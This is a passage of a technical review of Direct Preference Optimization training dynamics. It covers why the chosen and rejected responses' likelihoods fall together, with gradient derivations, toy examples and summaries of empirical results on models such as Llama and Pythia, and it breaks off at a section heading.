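The argument so far assumes that training reaches the ideal model, but the DPO loss on a finite set of pairs does not uniquely determine that model. Textbooks tend to omit this, as the original DPO paper did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that DPO raises the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, relative to the reference model, but then concludes that each update makes the chosen response itself more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes both claims too.

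The gap between the two claims is the likelihood underdetermination that Guo and colleagues named, and they trace it to one part of the loss. Suppose that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability P, and let Δ be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The expected DPO loss on this comparison equals

−(P − ½)Δ + KL(½ ‖ σ(Δ)) + ln 2,

where the divergence is between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(Δ). Guo and colleagues call the first term the optimiser and the second the regulariser. The optimiser pushes up the log-probability of any response that wins more than half of its comparisons. The regulariser doesn't depend on the labels at all. It is smallest when the two implicit rewards are equal, so it holds the model near the reference.

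If the regulariser covered every pair of possible responses, it would be at its minimum only when the model matched the reference exactly. Guo and colleagues prove that with this complete regulariser, any optimum multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant. Responses that usually win get a larger factor, and responses that usually lose get a smaller one. Because the probabilities must also sum to one, they are fully determined. In the four-response example, this rules out outcome two, where one unlabelled response stays at 0.10 and another rises from 0.10 to 0.675. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, and multiplying both probabilities in a pair by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The complete version would need a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible in practice, though the same paper builds a training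 method on an approximation.

Finite data also remove the limit on the margin, according to an argument by Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) that Fisch and colleagues summarise. If one response always beats another in the data, the Bradley-Terry model can fit those results only with an infinite difference in reward. The losing response's ideal probability is then zero, however large β is. Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so every recorded preference looks certain.

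If 75% of annotators would prefer the first response in a pair, the correct reward difference is ln 3, or 1.10, and with a β of 0.1 the ideal gap between the two log-ratios is 11 nats. But if the dataset holds only one label for that pair, in favour of the first response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 11 nats to 50 or 100. The shrinking gradient slows this growth. Its weight σ(−Δ) is 0.25 at 11 nats, 0.007 at 50 and about 0.00005 at 100.

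A wide gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected training responses is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned which responses are good. If every pair were labelled by coin toss, the labels would contain no information about quality. With many tosses per pair, the best margin would be close to zero, but with only one, the model could lower the loss by memorising the outcome, and the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses would keep moving apart.

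### Which minimum does training approach?

Fisch and colleagues show that a model can reach the lowest loss with nearly all its probability outside the data. They argue that this matters in practice because real models have billions of parameters, far more than the number of preference labels, so they can fit each pair separately. But gradient descent won't necessarily lead to such a minimum.

A simple model suggests that it needn't. Give every response its own adjustable score, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. A DPO step on a single pair raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount ε. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

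chosen: +ε(1 − p(y_w) + p(y_l)), rejected: −ε(1 + p(y_w) − p(y_l)).

The change is always positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one. If we apply this rule to the four-response example until the gap is ln 8, A goes from 0.40 to 0.77, B ends at 0.10, and C and D end at 0.07 each. The loss is the same as in outcome two, but training from this starting point would never reach that outcome.

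In this model, training does not directly raise or lower the probability of responses outside the data. Pan and colleagues make this point about good responses that the dataset doesn't cover. They also state a stronger theorem, that the probability of such a response does not change at all. That can't be right for a model like this one, because rescaling alone lowers C's probability from 0.10 to 0.07. Their practical warning still holds, since C is a good response and nothing in the data keeps its probability from falling.

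The outcome changes once responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a single score regardless of its position and context. Suppose that it knows four words, initially equally likely, and always writes three of them. The chosen response is "good clear answer" and the rejected one is "bad clear answer". Since DPO uses only the difference between them, it raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves "clear" and "answer" alone. The probabilities then develop as follows:

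| Gap between the log-ratios | "good clear answer" | "bad clear answer" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.4 nats | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 4 nats | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 8 nats | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 90% |

The chosen response's probability first rises and then collapses, because "good" takes probability away from the other two words that the response needs. More generally, Fisch and colleagues prove that for pairs of equal length, an upper limit on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training, and the probability moves to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. A real language model uses context and can learn that "good" belongs only at the start, so it won't necessarily fail this badly. But the example shows that the loss can lead training towards a degenerate model when responses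 have parts in common.

### Does the push on the rejected response take over?

Several papers argue from the gradient that DPO turns into a method for suppressing rejected responses. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves, instead of their logarithms. Writing s for the weight σ(rejected reward − chosen reward), the results are

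−βs / p(y_w) for the chosen response and +βs / p(y_l) for the rejected one.

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is p(y_w)/p(y_l) times as large as the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, ignoring sign. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 0.12, with a β of 0.1. Both derivatives then have a size of 0.42. If training raises the chosen response to 0.5 and lowers the rejected one to 0.001, the chosen response's derivative shrinks to 0.07 and the rejected response's grows to 35, which is 500 times as large. With β below 1, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative goes to infinity and the chosen response's derivative goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually loses the ability to improve the chosen responses.

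Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, reach a similar result using the ratio of each probability to its reference value. They infer that the loss lowers rejected responses faster than it raises chosen ones. This inference assumes that the chosen response has already risen above its reference probability and the rejected one has fallen below its own. The paper reports no experiments. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes the same division by the response's own probability and warns that rejected responses that are already very unlikely may keep becoming less likely throughout training.

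The formulas are correct, but they make the imbalance look larger than it is. Training changes probabilities only through the network's weights, and a given change in the weights moves a probability roughly in proportion to its size. This cancels the division by p(y_l). Measured per nat of log-probability, the two pushes have the same size, βs, at every stage. In the numerical example both are 0.035. Both shrink as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so the push on the network doesn't keep growing even though the derivative goes to infinity.

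A milder imbalance remains after this correction because probabilities cannot exceed one. At each position, the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities. Raising the score of a token with probability p by a small amount ε raises its log-probability by about (1 − p)ε. A chosen token at 0.95 gains only 0.05ε, and its total possible gain is about 0.05 nats. Lowering the score of a rejected token at 0.05 by the same amount lowers its log-probability by 0.95ε, and that log-probability can keep falling without limit. As training moves chosen tokens toward one and rejected tokens toward zero, more of the growth in the margin has to come from the rejected side.

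This explains why rejected responses fall faster than chosen ones rise, but not why chosen responses would fall. To explain that, Yan and colleagues add the claim that the two responses share many tokens and patterns, so the rejected response pulls the chosen one down once the upward push on the chosen one has weakened. They tested the idea on a toy problem with four prompts and ten responses, in which a small three-layer network assigned the probabilities. The preference data covered eight of the responses, each starting at a probability of 0.12, and left out the other two. Over 500 passes of DPO, the chosen responses first became more likely while the rejected ones became less likely. Later the chosen responses also became less likely, and the two responses outside the data became more likely.

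*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots the same sequence, in which the chosen response's probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's probability falls steadily. Under its main theorem, the chosen response can lose probability when the two responses are similar. The agreement is encouraging, but results from a network choosing among ten fixed responses cannot establish how a language model behaves.

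### When does preference training produce two-peaked outputs?

The theory also applies to the text a trained model writes, not just the scores it assigns. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that an annotator has an ideal distribution of outputs in mind and, when shown two options, picks each with probability proportional to its density in that distribution. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward equal to the log-density. Fitting rewards to enough comparisons therefore recovers the annotator's ideal distribution, however many peaks it has.

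They first checked this on a single number between −10 and 10. The simulated annotator liked values near −2.5 and 2.5 and disliked most values in between. After training on 32,768 comparisons, a small network reproduced both peaks. They then used DPO to train a simple generative model on comparisons from the same kind of annotator. The model matched the theoretical optimum, which is the starting distribution multiplied by the annotator's density raised to the power 1/β.

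That exponent matters for language models. Dumoulin and colleagues ran DPO with β at 1, 4 and 16, values that leave the annotator's density unchanged or flatten it. At a β of 0.1, the exponent is 10. The taller of the annotator's two peaks is 2.7 times as high as the other, and raising both to the tenth power makes it about 18,000 times as high, so the model would produce almost nothing but values near −2.5. When β is small, the outputs have one peak even if the annotator has two clear favourites, unless the favourites are almost exactly equal.

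The case is different when two annotators each have one favourite. Dumoulin and colleagues describe one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. The dataset records which coffee won each comparison but not who judged it. A model trained as if one person gave all the labels ends up favouring lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys. The iced-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm to hot and the hot-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm to iced, so lukewarm wins comparisons against both extremes.

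The researchers repeated the comparison with text. They started with a Transformer trained on sentences of fewer than 50 tokens from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard text collection. Two other models served as simulated annotators, one trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The starting model wrote 32,768 pairs of sentences, which the researchers labelled in two ways. In one dataset, a coin toss decided which annotator judged each pair. In the other, a single annotator judged every pair using the average of the two models' densities, and so rated both short and long sentences above medium ones.

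The model trained on labels from the single annotator with two favourites had two peaks in its sentence lengths. The model trained on the mixture of two annotators' labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained on either annotator's labels alone. Both datasets combined the same two tastes in equal parts, so the difference came from how the labels combined them.

All the judgements in this experiment used log-probability per token, because total log-probability favours short sentences. An annotator using totals preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, even when it was the model trained only on long sentences. Dividing by length reduced the figure to 5%.

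The two peaks that Dumoulin and colleagues obtained separate short sentences from long ones, and the annotator liked both, so the peaks don't correspond to good and bad responses. A model that had separated good from bad perfectly could produce outputs with any number of peaks. Real preference data usually pool the judgements of many people, which makes the lukewarm outcome possible. In the coffee problem, Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a model that assumed two hidden groups of annotators. They recovered the two tastes without knowing who had made each judgement, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

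## What do density plots and likelihood curves show?

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 measured how DPO changes the log-probabilities of responses in open models of 355 million to 8 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the chosen responses became less likely, and where the researchers also measured rejected responses, those dropped further. The gap between the chosen and rejected response in a pair therefore widened, but none of the papers tests whether the likelihoods form two peaks.

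### Held-out responses before and after DPO

Yang and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of whole responses before and after DPO. They started with a Llama 3-8B model that had been through SFT on chat conversations, and trained it with DPO for one pass over UltraFeedback. In that dataset, several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 picks the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers then scored the pairs in UltraFeedback's held-out test split and plotted separate densities for the chosen and rejected responses. They plotted the density of margins beside these.

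After SFT, most chosen and rejected responses were in the same high-probability region. After DPO, far fewer of either were in that region, and the average log-probability over the test set had fallen for both. Likelihood displacement therefore occurs on new responses as well as on training data. The margins, which had all been zero, spread out.

Yang and colleagues add that the densities rose in some other regions, but this doesn't show that any response became more likely. The area under a density curve is always one, so a drop in one place requires a rise somewhere else. Even if every response had lost probability, the curve would have risen at the lower values where those responses ended up.

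Response length could explain much of the change in shape. The DPO model had a perplexity of 18.996 on the held-out chosen responses, so it typically gave each token a probability of about 1 in 19, or a log-probability of −2.94 nats. A model trained with 5% less weight on the rejected response had a perplexity of 4.475, or −1.50 nats per token. The table applies these two rates to a short answer and a long one.

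| Length of answer | Total at −1.50 nats per token | Total at −2.94 nats per token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −15 | −29 | 14 nats |
| 400 tokens | −599 | −1,178 | 578 nats |

Lowering the probability of every token by the same factor barely moves short answers but moves long ones a lot. The density then becomes lower near zero and gains a longer tail, even if good and bad responses are no further apart than before. Yang and colleagues don't report perplexity for the SFT model, so these figures compare two training methods but don't measure the change from the starting point.

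The plots are weak evidence about separation because the paper does not measure how much the chosen and rejected densities overlap. The plots also pool all prompts, so they could hide a clear separation within each prompt.

Density plots and likelihood curves are better evidence of a joint fall, since pooling preserves averages. The average likelihood of held-out chosen responses fell, so DPO made the model worse at predicting the kind of answer GPT-4 picked. Other models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, so the likelihood of the chosen ones could have risen, and its fall was not mathematically necessary.

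A density plot of margins can fail to show such a fall. Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 1% less weight on the rejected response. Its chosen log-probabilities had a clearly different density from the ordinary DPO model's, but its margins and reward accuracy were almost the same.

### Individual chosen responses over four epochs

The average likelihood of responses can fall even when most become more likely, if a few become much less likely. To see what happened to individual responses, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred summary. They trained for four epochs (passes over the data) using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. After each epoch, they plotted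 a histogram of log(p / p_ref) for all 92,900 preferred summaries in the training set.

During DPO training, the histogram shifted towards more negative values, and both the mean and the median fell. A negative median means that at least half of the chosen summaries had become less likely than under the reference model, so a few extreme cases can't account for the falling mean.

These histograms are easier to interpret than plots of raw log-probabilities because they leave out the prompt-to-prompt variation in reference log-probabilities. But they include only chosen summaries, so they can't show whether implicit rewards separate good responses from bad ones. That would require plotting the rejected summaries on the same axis, preferably using held-out pairs.

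Pipano and colleagues also report that 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. This percentage excludes summaries that held steady or gained in the first epoch. The paper does not report what share of all chosen summaries fell in that epoch. If it were 40%, only about 40% of all chosen summaries would have fallen in all four epochs.

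The following table gives the percentages for two models. SquaredPO is the researchers' altered loss, which is meant to resist large falls in probability.

| Of the chosen responses that fell in epoch 1, the share that also fell in | Llama-3-8B, TL;DR, DPO | Llama-3-8B, TL;DR, SquaredPO | Qwen2-0.5B, UltraFeedback, DPO | Qwen2-0.5B, UltraFeedback, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
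| epochs 2 and 3 | 99.74% | 9.38% | 39.99% | 6.24% |
| epochs 2, 3 and 4 | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

Another plot in the paper helps estimate the share of chosen summaries that lost probability. It follows ten chosen summaries picked at random from the TL;DR training set, and with DPO all ten lost probability in every epoch. If fewer than 74% of chosen summaries behaved this way, all ten in a random sample would do so less than 5% of the time. The steady fall therefore probably affected a large majority of the chosen summaries, though a sample of ten can't establish that it affected nearly all of them.

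The smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, behaved differently. Of its chosen responses that fell in both of the first two epochs, 57% did not fall in the third. These responses could still have ended far below their starting probability. For example, a response whose log-ratio went from −5 to −9, then −8.9, then −12 would be among the 57%. The two experiments used different datasets, so the difference could come from the data or from the model.

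Each percentage in the DPO and SquaredPO columns counts only the responses that fell in the first epoch under that loss, so the two columns for a model describe different sets of responses. The percentages also don't measure the size of the falls.

### How much the average responses lose

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked chosen and rejected responses together over a very long training run. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of assistant replies compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average log-probability of the responses in those pairs.

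| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first epoch and the last, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 61.1 nats on average, while that of the rejected responses fell by 178.0. This imbalance grew during training, from 2.3 nats lost by the rejected responses for every nat lost by the chosen ones up to epoch 100, to 3.7 after that.

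A model of this size could probably have memorised all 100 chosen responses and made each of them very likely, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the fall in their likelihood.

The growing gap is weak evidence of learning, because memorising the 100 pairs would also widen it. A gap of 128.6 nats also does not guarantee that the density has two peaks. Two normal curves with equal spread would produce two peaks only if each had a standard deviation below about 64 nats. Sasaki and Sato report averages but no spread, so the shape of the density is unknown.

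Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, for five epochs on about 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and measured changes in log-probability on held-out data. Relative to the SFT model, chosen responses fell by an average of 11.90 nats, which makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, and rejected ones fell by 26.35. The model's most likely output rose by 5.85 nats.

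With β at 0.1, the average implicit reward was −1.19 for chosen responses and −2.64 for rejected ones. If the chosen responses were good and the rejected ones bad, ideal training would have made the chosen average positive. But many chosen responses in HH-RLHF may be only the better of two mediocre ones, in which case both averages could be negative even for an ideal model.

Mouiche and Bahi also scored text unrelated to the prompt, including answers to other questions and scrambled words. Its log-probability fell by 27.55 nats on average, slightly more than that of the rejected responses. They treat this as collateral damage, but irrelevant and scrambled answers are also bad answers, so a model learning to separate good from bad should make them less likely. Although the drop in the chosen responses doesn't fit that kind of learning, the order of the three averages does, since the chosen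 responses fell the least.

The size of these losses is uncertain. In an appendix, Mouiche and Bahi report an average change of −4.84 nats for chosen responses under ordinary DPO, compared with −11.90 for the same model and the same stated amount of training. They don't explain the difference. A loss of 4.84 nats makes a response about 130 times less likely, while a loss of 11.90 makes it about 150,000 times less likely. Both changes are negative, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

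### Models whose chosen responses barely fell

Chosen responses don't always lose probability. Mouiche and Bahi repeated the experiment with other models and with UltraFeedback. In LLaMA-7B, the probability of chosen responses hardly changed on HH-RLHF and rose on UltraFeedback. In Qwen1.5-7B, a model of similar size, their log-probability fell by 6.24 nats on HH-RLHF, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

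The amount of learning may explain part of the difference. DPO gives each pair less weight as its margin widens, so a large drop in the average weight means the model has learned to fit many of the preferences. The last column of the table gives this drop on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples.

| Model and data | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Drop in average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
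| Pythia-410M, HH-RLHF | −11.90 | −26.35 | 43.5% |
| Pythia-410M, UltraFeedback | −7.33 | not given | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, HH-RLHF | −6.24 | −10.45 | 16.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | −0.06 | −0.88 | 3.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, UltraFeedback | +1.13 | not given | 5.0% |

LLaMA-7B had learned very little from either dataset. On HH-RLHF, the log-probability of chosen responses minus that of rejected ones rose by only 0.82 nats relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, that is a margin of 0.08, which gives a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.69 before training. The chosen responses may have kept their probability mainly because DPO had barely changed the model.

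The 1.13-nat gain on UltraFeedback is an exception to the joint fall, but it also comes from a run with little learning. In Yan and colleagues' toy experiment, chosen responses became more likely early in training and then less likely. LLaMA-7B could have been in a similar early phase, and only longer training would show whether the gain lasts.

The amount of learning can't fully explain this. Pythia's average weight dropped further on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF, yet its chosen responses lost less likelihood. The data evidently matter too, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of the amount of learning with so few combinations of model and dataset.

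### Do the pairs themselves form two groups?

DPO might also divide the pairs into learned and unlearned ones, which could give the density of margins two peaks. Sasaki and Sato looked at something close to this by adding up the weight that each pair received over training. If all pairs were equally hard, the top 10% would receive 10% of the total weight.

In GPT-2 Medium, trained on 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the share of the top 10% grew from 11% after one epoch to 32% after 100 and 44% after 1,000. Newer and larger models reached similar levels much faster. Within three epochs on 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the share rose from about 12% to 52% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 11% to 44% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Sasaki and Sato describe the weights as increasingly polarised, with a few pairs still gaining weight while the rest have nearly stopped.

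Polarised weights do not require two groups of margins, because the weight falls very steeply as the margin grows. Suppose that the margins were spread perfectly evenly between 0 and 10, with no peaks at all. The hardest tenth of the pairs, with margins between 0 and 1, would then receive

(ln 2 − ln(1 + e⁻¹)) / (ln 2 − ln(1 + e⁻¹⁰)) ≈ 0.55

of the total weight at that moment. That is more than the top 10% held in any of these experiments. The weights do show that a minority of pairs drives the later stages of training. To find out whether those pairs form a distinct group, researchers would have to examine the margins themselves.

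### Lower likelihoods and the quality of answers

A model's answers can improve while the chosen responses become less likely. DPO made the Llama 3-8B model that Yang and colleagues plotted less likely to write the chosen responses in the test split. But its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks graded by another model, rose from 5.64 out of 10 after SFT to 6.51 after DPO. Qwen 2-7B rose from 5.88 to 6.88 with the same training data.

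Pipano and colleagues found the opposite with longer training. They had GPT-4 compare the DPO model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's. The DPO model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The average log-probability of the chosen summaries in the training set fell throughout, including during the first epoch, when quality had not yet suffered. A fall in that average therefore doesn't show whether a model is improving or getting worse.

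Lowering the probability of some responses also seems useful in itself. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods on simplified problems and on full language models. Methods that lower the probability of some responses, or that train on the model's own samples, generally did better than methods that only raise the likelihood of good responses in a fixed dataset. The advantage was greatest when the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. When it already gave them high probability, just raising the likelihood of good examples could work well.

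## Why do good and bad responses fall together?

A language model uses the same weights to score every response, so a training step that makes a rejected response less likely also changes the probability of other responses, including the chosen one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). The DPO loss allows the probabilities of both responses to fall (likelihood underdetermination), and gradient entanglement helps explain why they so often do.

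### One step on one pair

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as that weight increases. Write g_w for the chosen response's gradient and g_l for the rejected one's. A DPO step on one pair changes the weights by

C (g_w − g_l), where C = learning rate × β × σ(rejected reward − chosen reward).

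If the step is small, the change in a response's log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient and the change in the weights, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives

chosen change ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

rejected change ≈ C (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where ‖g‖ is the norm, or length, of a gradient. The chosen response becomes more likely only if its squared norm exceeds the inner product of the two gradients. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap between the responses widens even when both fall.

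Suppose the chosen gradient has a norm of 1, the rejected gradient has a norm of 3, and the cosine between them is 0.5. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the norms, and it is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction. The inner product is therefore 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In units of C, the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected response by 1.5 − 9 = −7.5, so both fall and the gap between them grows by 7. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change the norms or the cosine.

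| Chosen norm | Rejected norm | Cosine | Chosen change | Rejected change | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −7.5 | +7 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.4 | −8.4 | +8.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +7.5 | +0.5 | +7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The chosen response becomes less likely only if the cosine between the two gradients exceeds ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖, the length of the chosen gradient divided by the length of the rejected one. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, this requires the rejected gradient to be longer. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely.

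Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and found cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. At a cosine of 0.85, the chosen log-probability rises and the rejected one falls only if neither gradient is more than about 18% longer than the other. The rejected gradient was often longer. On held-out summaries, both log-probabilities fell in Llama-3 8B, but both rose in Mistral 7B, mostly towards the end of training.

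Training itself may make the rejected response's gradient larger, because DPO keeps making the rejected tokens less likely, and unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients. This is because a token's log-probability is more sensitive to its score when the token is unlikely. The growing gradient would explain why the log-probability of chosen responses sometimes rises first and falls later. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a small probing dataset. This quantity started positive and turned negative, consistent with the chosen log-probability rising and later falling. The corresponding term for the rejected response was negative throughout.

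*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equations for continuous training and also finds that the two gradients usually point in similar directions. It uses the equations to predict whether each likelihood will rise or fall, but not its exact trajectory.

### Which tokens couple the two responses?

To find out where the similarity comes from, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on short statements labelled positive or negative. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected one gave the opposite. The researchers varied how many other words the two responses shared.

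| Chosen response | Cosine of the two gradients | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | drops below zero early and stays there | rises |
| "Positive sentiment" | above zero | falls |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | higher still | falls further |

They also compared gradients word by word for the response "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were much more similar, with cosine similarities sometimes close to 1.

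"Positive" and "negative" compete for probability at the same position, so raising one lowers the other. But the model predicts a later word such as "sentiment" in much the same way after either label, so a training step that makes it less likely after "negative" also makes it less likely after "positive".

Suppose the repeated word "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" in the chosen response and 0.6 after "negative" in the rejected one. One other word has the remaining probability in each case, and training changes the two words' scores by the same amounts in both contexts. The gradients for the two scores are (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. The formulas give "sentiment" a log-probability change of 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06 in the chosen response and 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24 in the rejected one. If "positive" and "negative" each started with a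 probability of 0.5, the chosen response gains 1.0 at "positive", so 17 repeated words like "sentiment" would outweigh that gain.

Yuan and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model, where the chosen response's probability falls further when the two responses share a longer ending. Words before the point where the responses differ have no direct effect, because their gradients are identical and cancel. They assume that the words in the shared ending are more probable after the chosen label than after the rejected one. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, "sentiment" would become more likely in both responses.

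In ordinary preference data, most of the shared words are very common. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, found that 69 token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF, and 85.9% of the token occurrences shared by the two responses in a pair. When they recomputed the gradients at several points in a DPO run without the terms for frequent tokens such as "the" and commas, the average cosine between the gradients was lower every time.

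These frequent tokens also carry little information about quality. When Saini and colleagues gave a separate reward model only the frequent tokens of each response, its choices matched the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely above chance. They matched 61.4% of the time with those tokens removed and 67.8% with whole responses. Much of the coupling therefore seems to come from text that has little to do with why one response is better.

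However, the gradient condition did not predict the direction of change in the sentiment experiment. Yuan and colleagues report that the responses with shared endings satisfied the condition, so the chosen log-probability should have risen, but it fell. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition covers only one pair, while a training step combines many, and in this experiment every pair in a dataset had the same ending.

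### Spillover between pairs

When a step uses a batch of pairs, the change in one chosen response is the sum of the effects of all of them. For chosen response i, with gradient g_i, the formula becomes

chosen change ≈ effect of its own pair + Σ Cⱼ g_i · (g_wⱼ − g_lⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other pairs j. Even weak effects can add up. If a response's own pair raises its log-probability by 1 unit, and each of 99 other pairs lowers it by 0.02, the response loses 0.98 units overall. It falls even though its own pair satisfies the condition.

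Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared training on a single pair with training on a whole batch. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. After one step on a whole batch, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

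Kim and colleagues' theory predicts that, if responses don't affect one another, a response becomes more likely when it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts. Before training, the model's implicit rewards give each side a 50% chance of winning. A chosen response that appears in only one comparison has won 100% of its comparisons, so it should become more likely. They attribute the fall to updates from other pairs that spill over to responses with related meanings. The contrast between one pair and a batch is good evidence for spillover, but it doesn't establish that meaning carries the effect, since shared words or style could do the same.

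*GAW-PO* (2026), a training method, treats the problem as one that crosses pairs, where making a rejected response less likely can also lower the probability of chosen responses in other pairs. It compares the gradient of each rejected token with that of its own chosen response and with the average over all chosen responses, and protects tokens whose gradients align with either. Replacing the single average with four clusters of chosen gradients raised the overall benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94, which is little evidence that the finer grouping matters.

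### A shift shared by every response

If spillover is broad enough, training could lower the log-probability of nearly all text by a similar amount, while also creating a smaller difference between good and bad responses. This could be called a global likelihood shift. The closest published counterpart is the common-mode offset isolated in *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), a single change inside the model that is common to prompts, token positions and both responses in a pair.

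The offset is a change in the final hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes at each position just before it scores the possible next tokens. Measuring it requires only a checkpoint from before training and one from after. Li and colleagues ran both models on the same rejected responses and subtracted the old hidden state from the new one at every position. They averaged these differences over all positions, and then over 80 responses, to get the offset. The residual is what remains of the difference at each position after the offset is subtracted.

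Most of their runs used a loss that, unlike DPO's, ranks responses by their average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Most runs also started from base models, which had not been through SFT. The training data were UltraFeedback and 5,383 lists of four responses about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be.

The offset pointed in almost the same direction across responses. When the researchers computed it separately for each of 900 rejected responses, the median cosine similarity with the overall average was above 0.97 in all six runs they checked. The cosine similarity between the offsets for the chosen and rejected responses in a pair ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

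A common direction in the hidden states need not lower all likelihoods equally, so Li and colleagues tested separately whether it does. They added only the offset to the original model's hidden states and scored held-out responses again. The table gives the average changes in nats per token, and its last column gives the average absolute change in the gap.

| Training run that produced the offset | Chosen | Rejected | Change in gap |
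|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving, per-token ranking | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, per-token ranking | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback, per-token ranking | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.72 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, per-token ranking | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.36 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, DPO | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.028 |

In the four per-token runs, the offset lowered both scores by about 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends on the gap has little effect on such a change. For small shifts, the loss responds only to the part of the offset along the difference between the chosen and rejected score gradients, and the cosine between the offset and that difference was at most 0.16.

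### How the offset ruins the text

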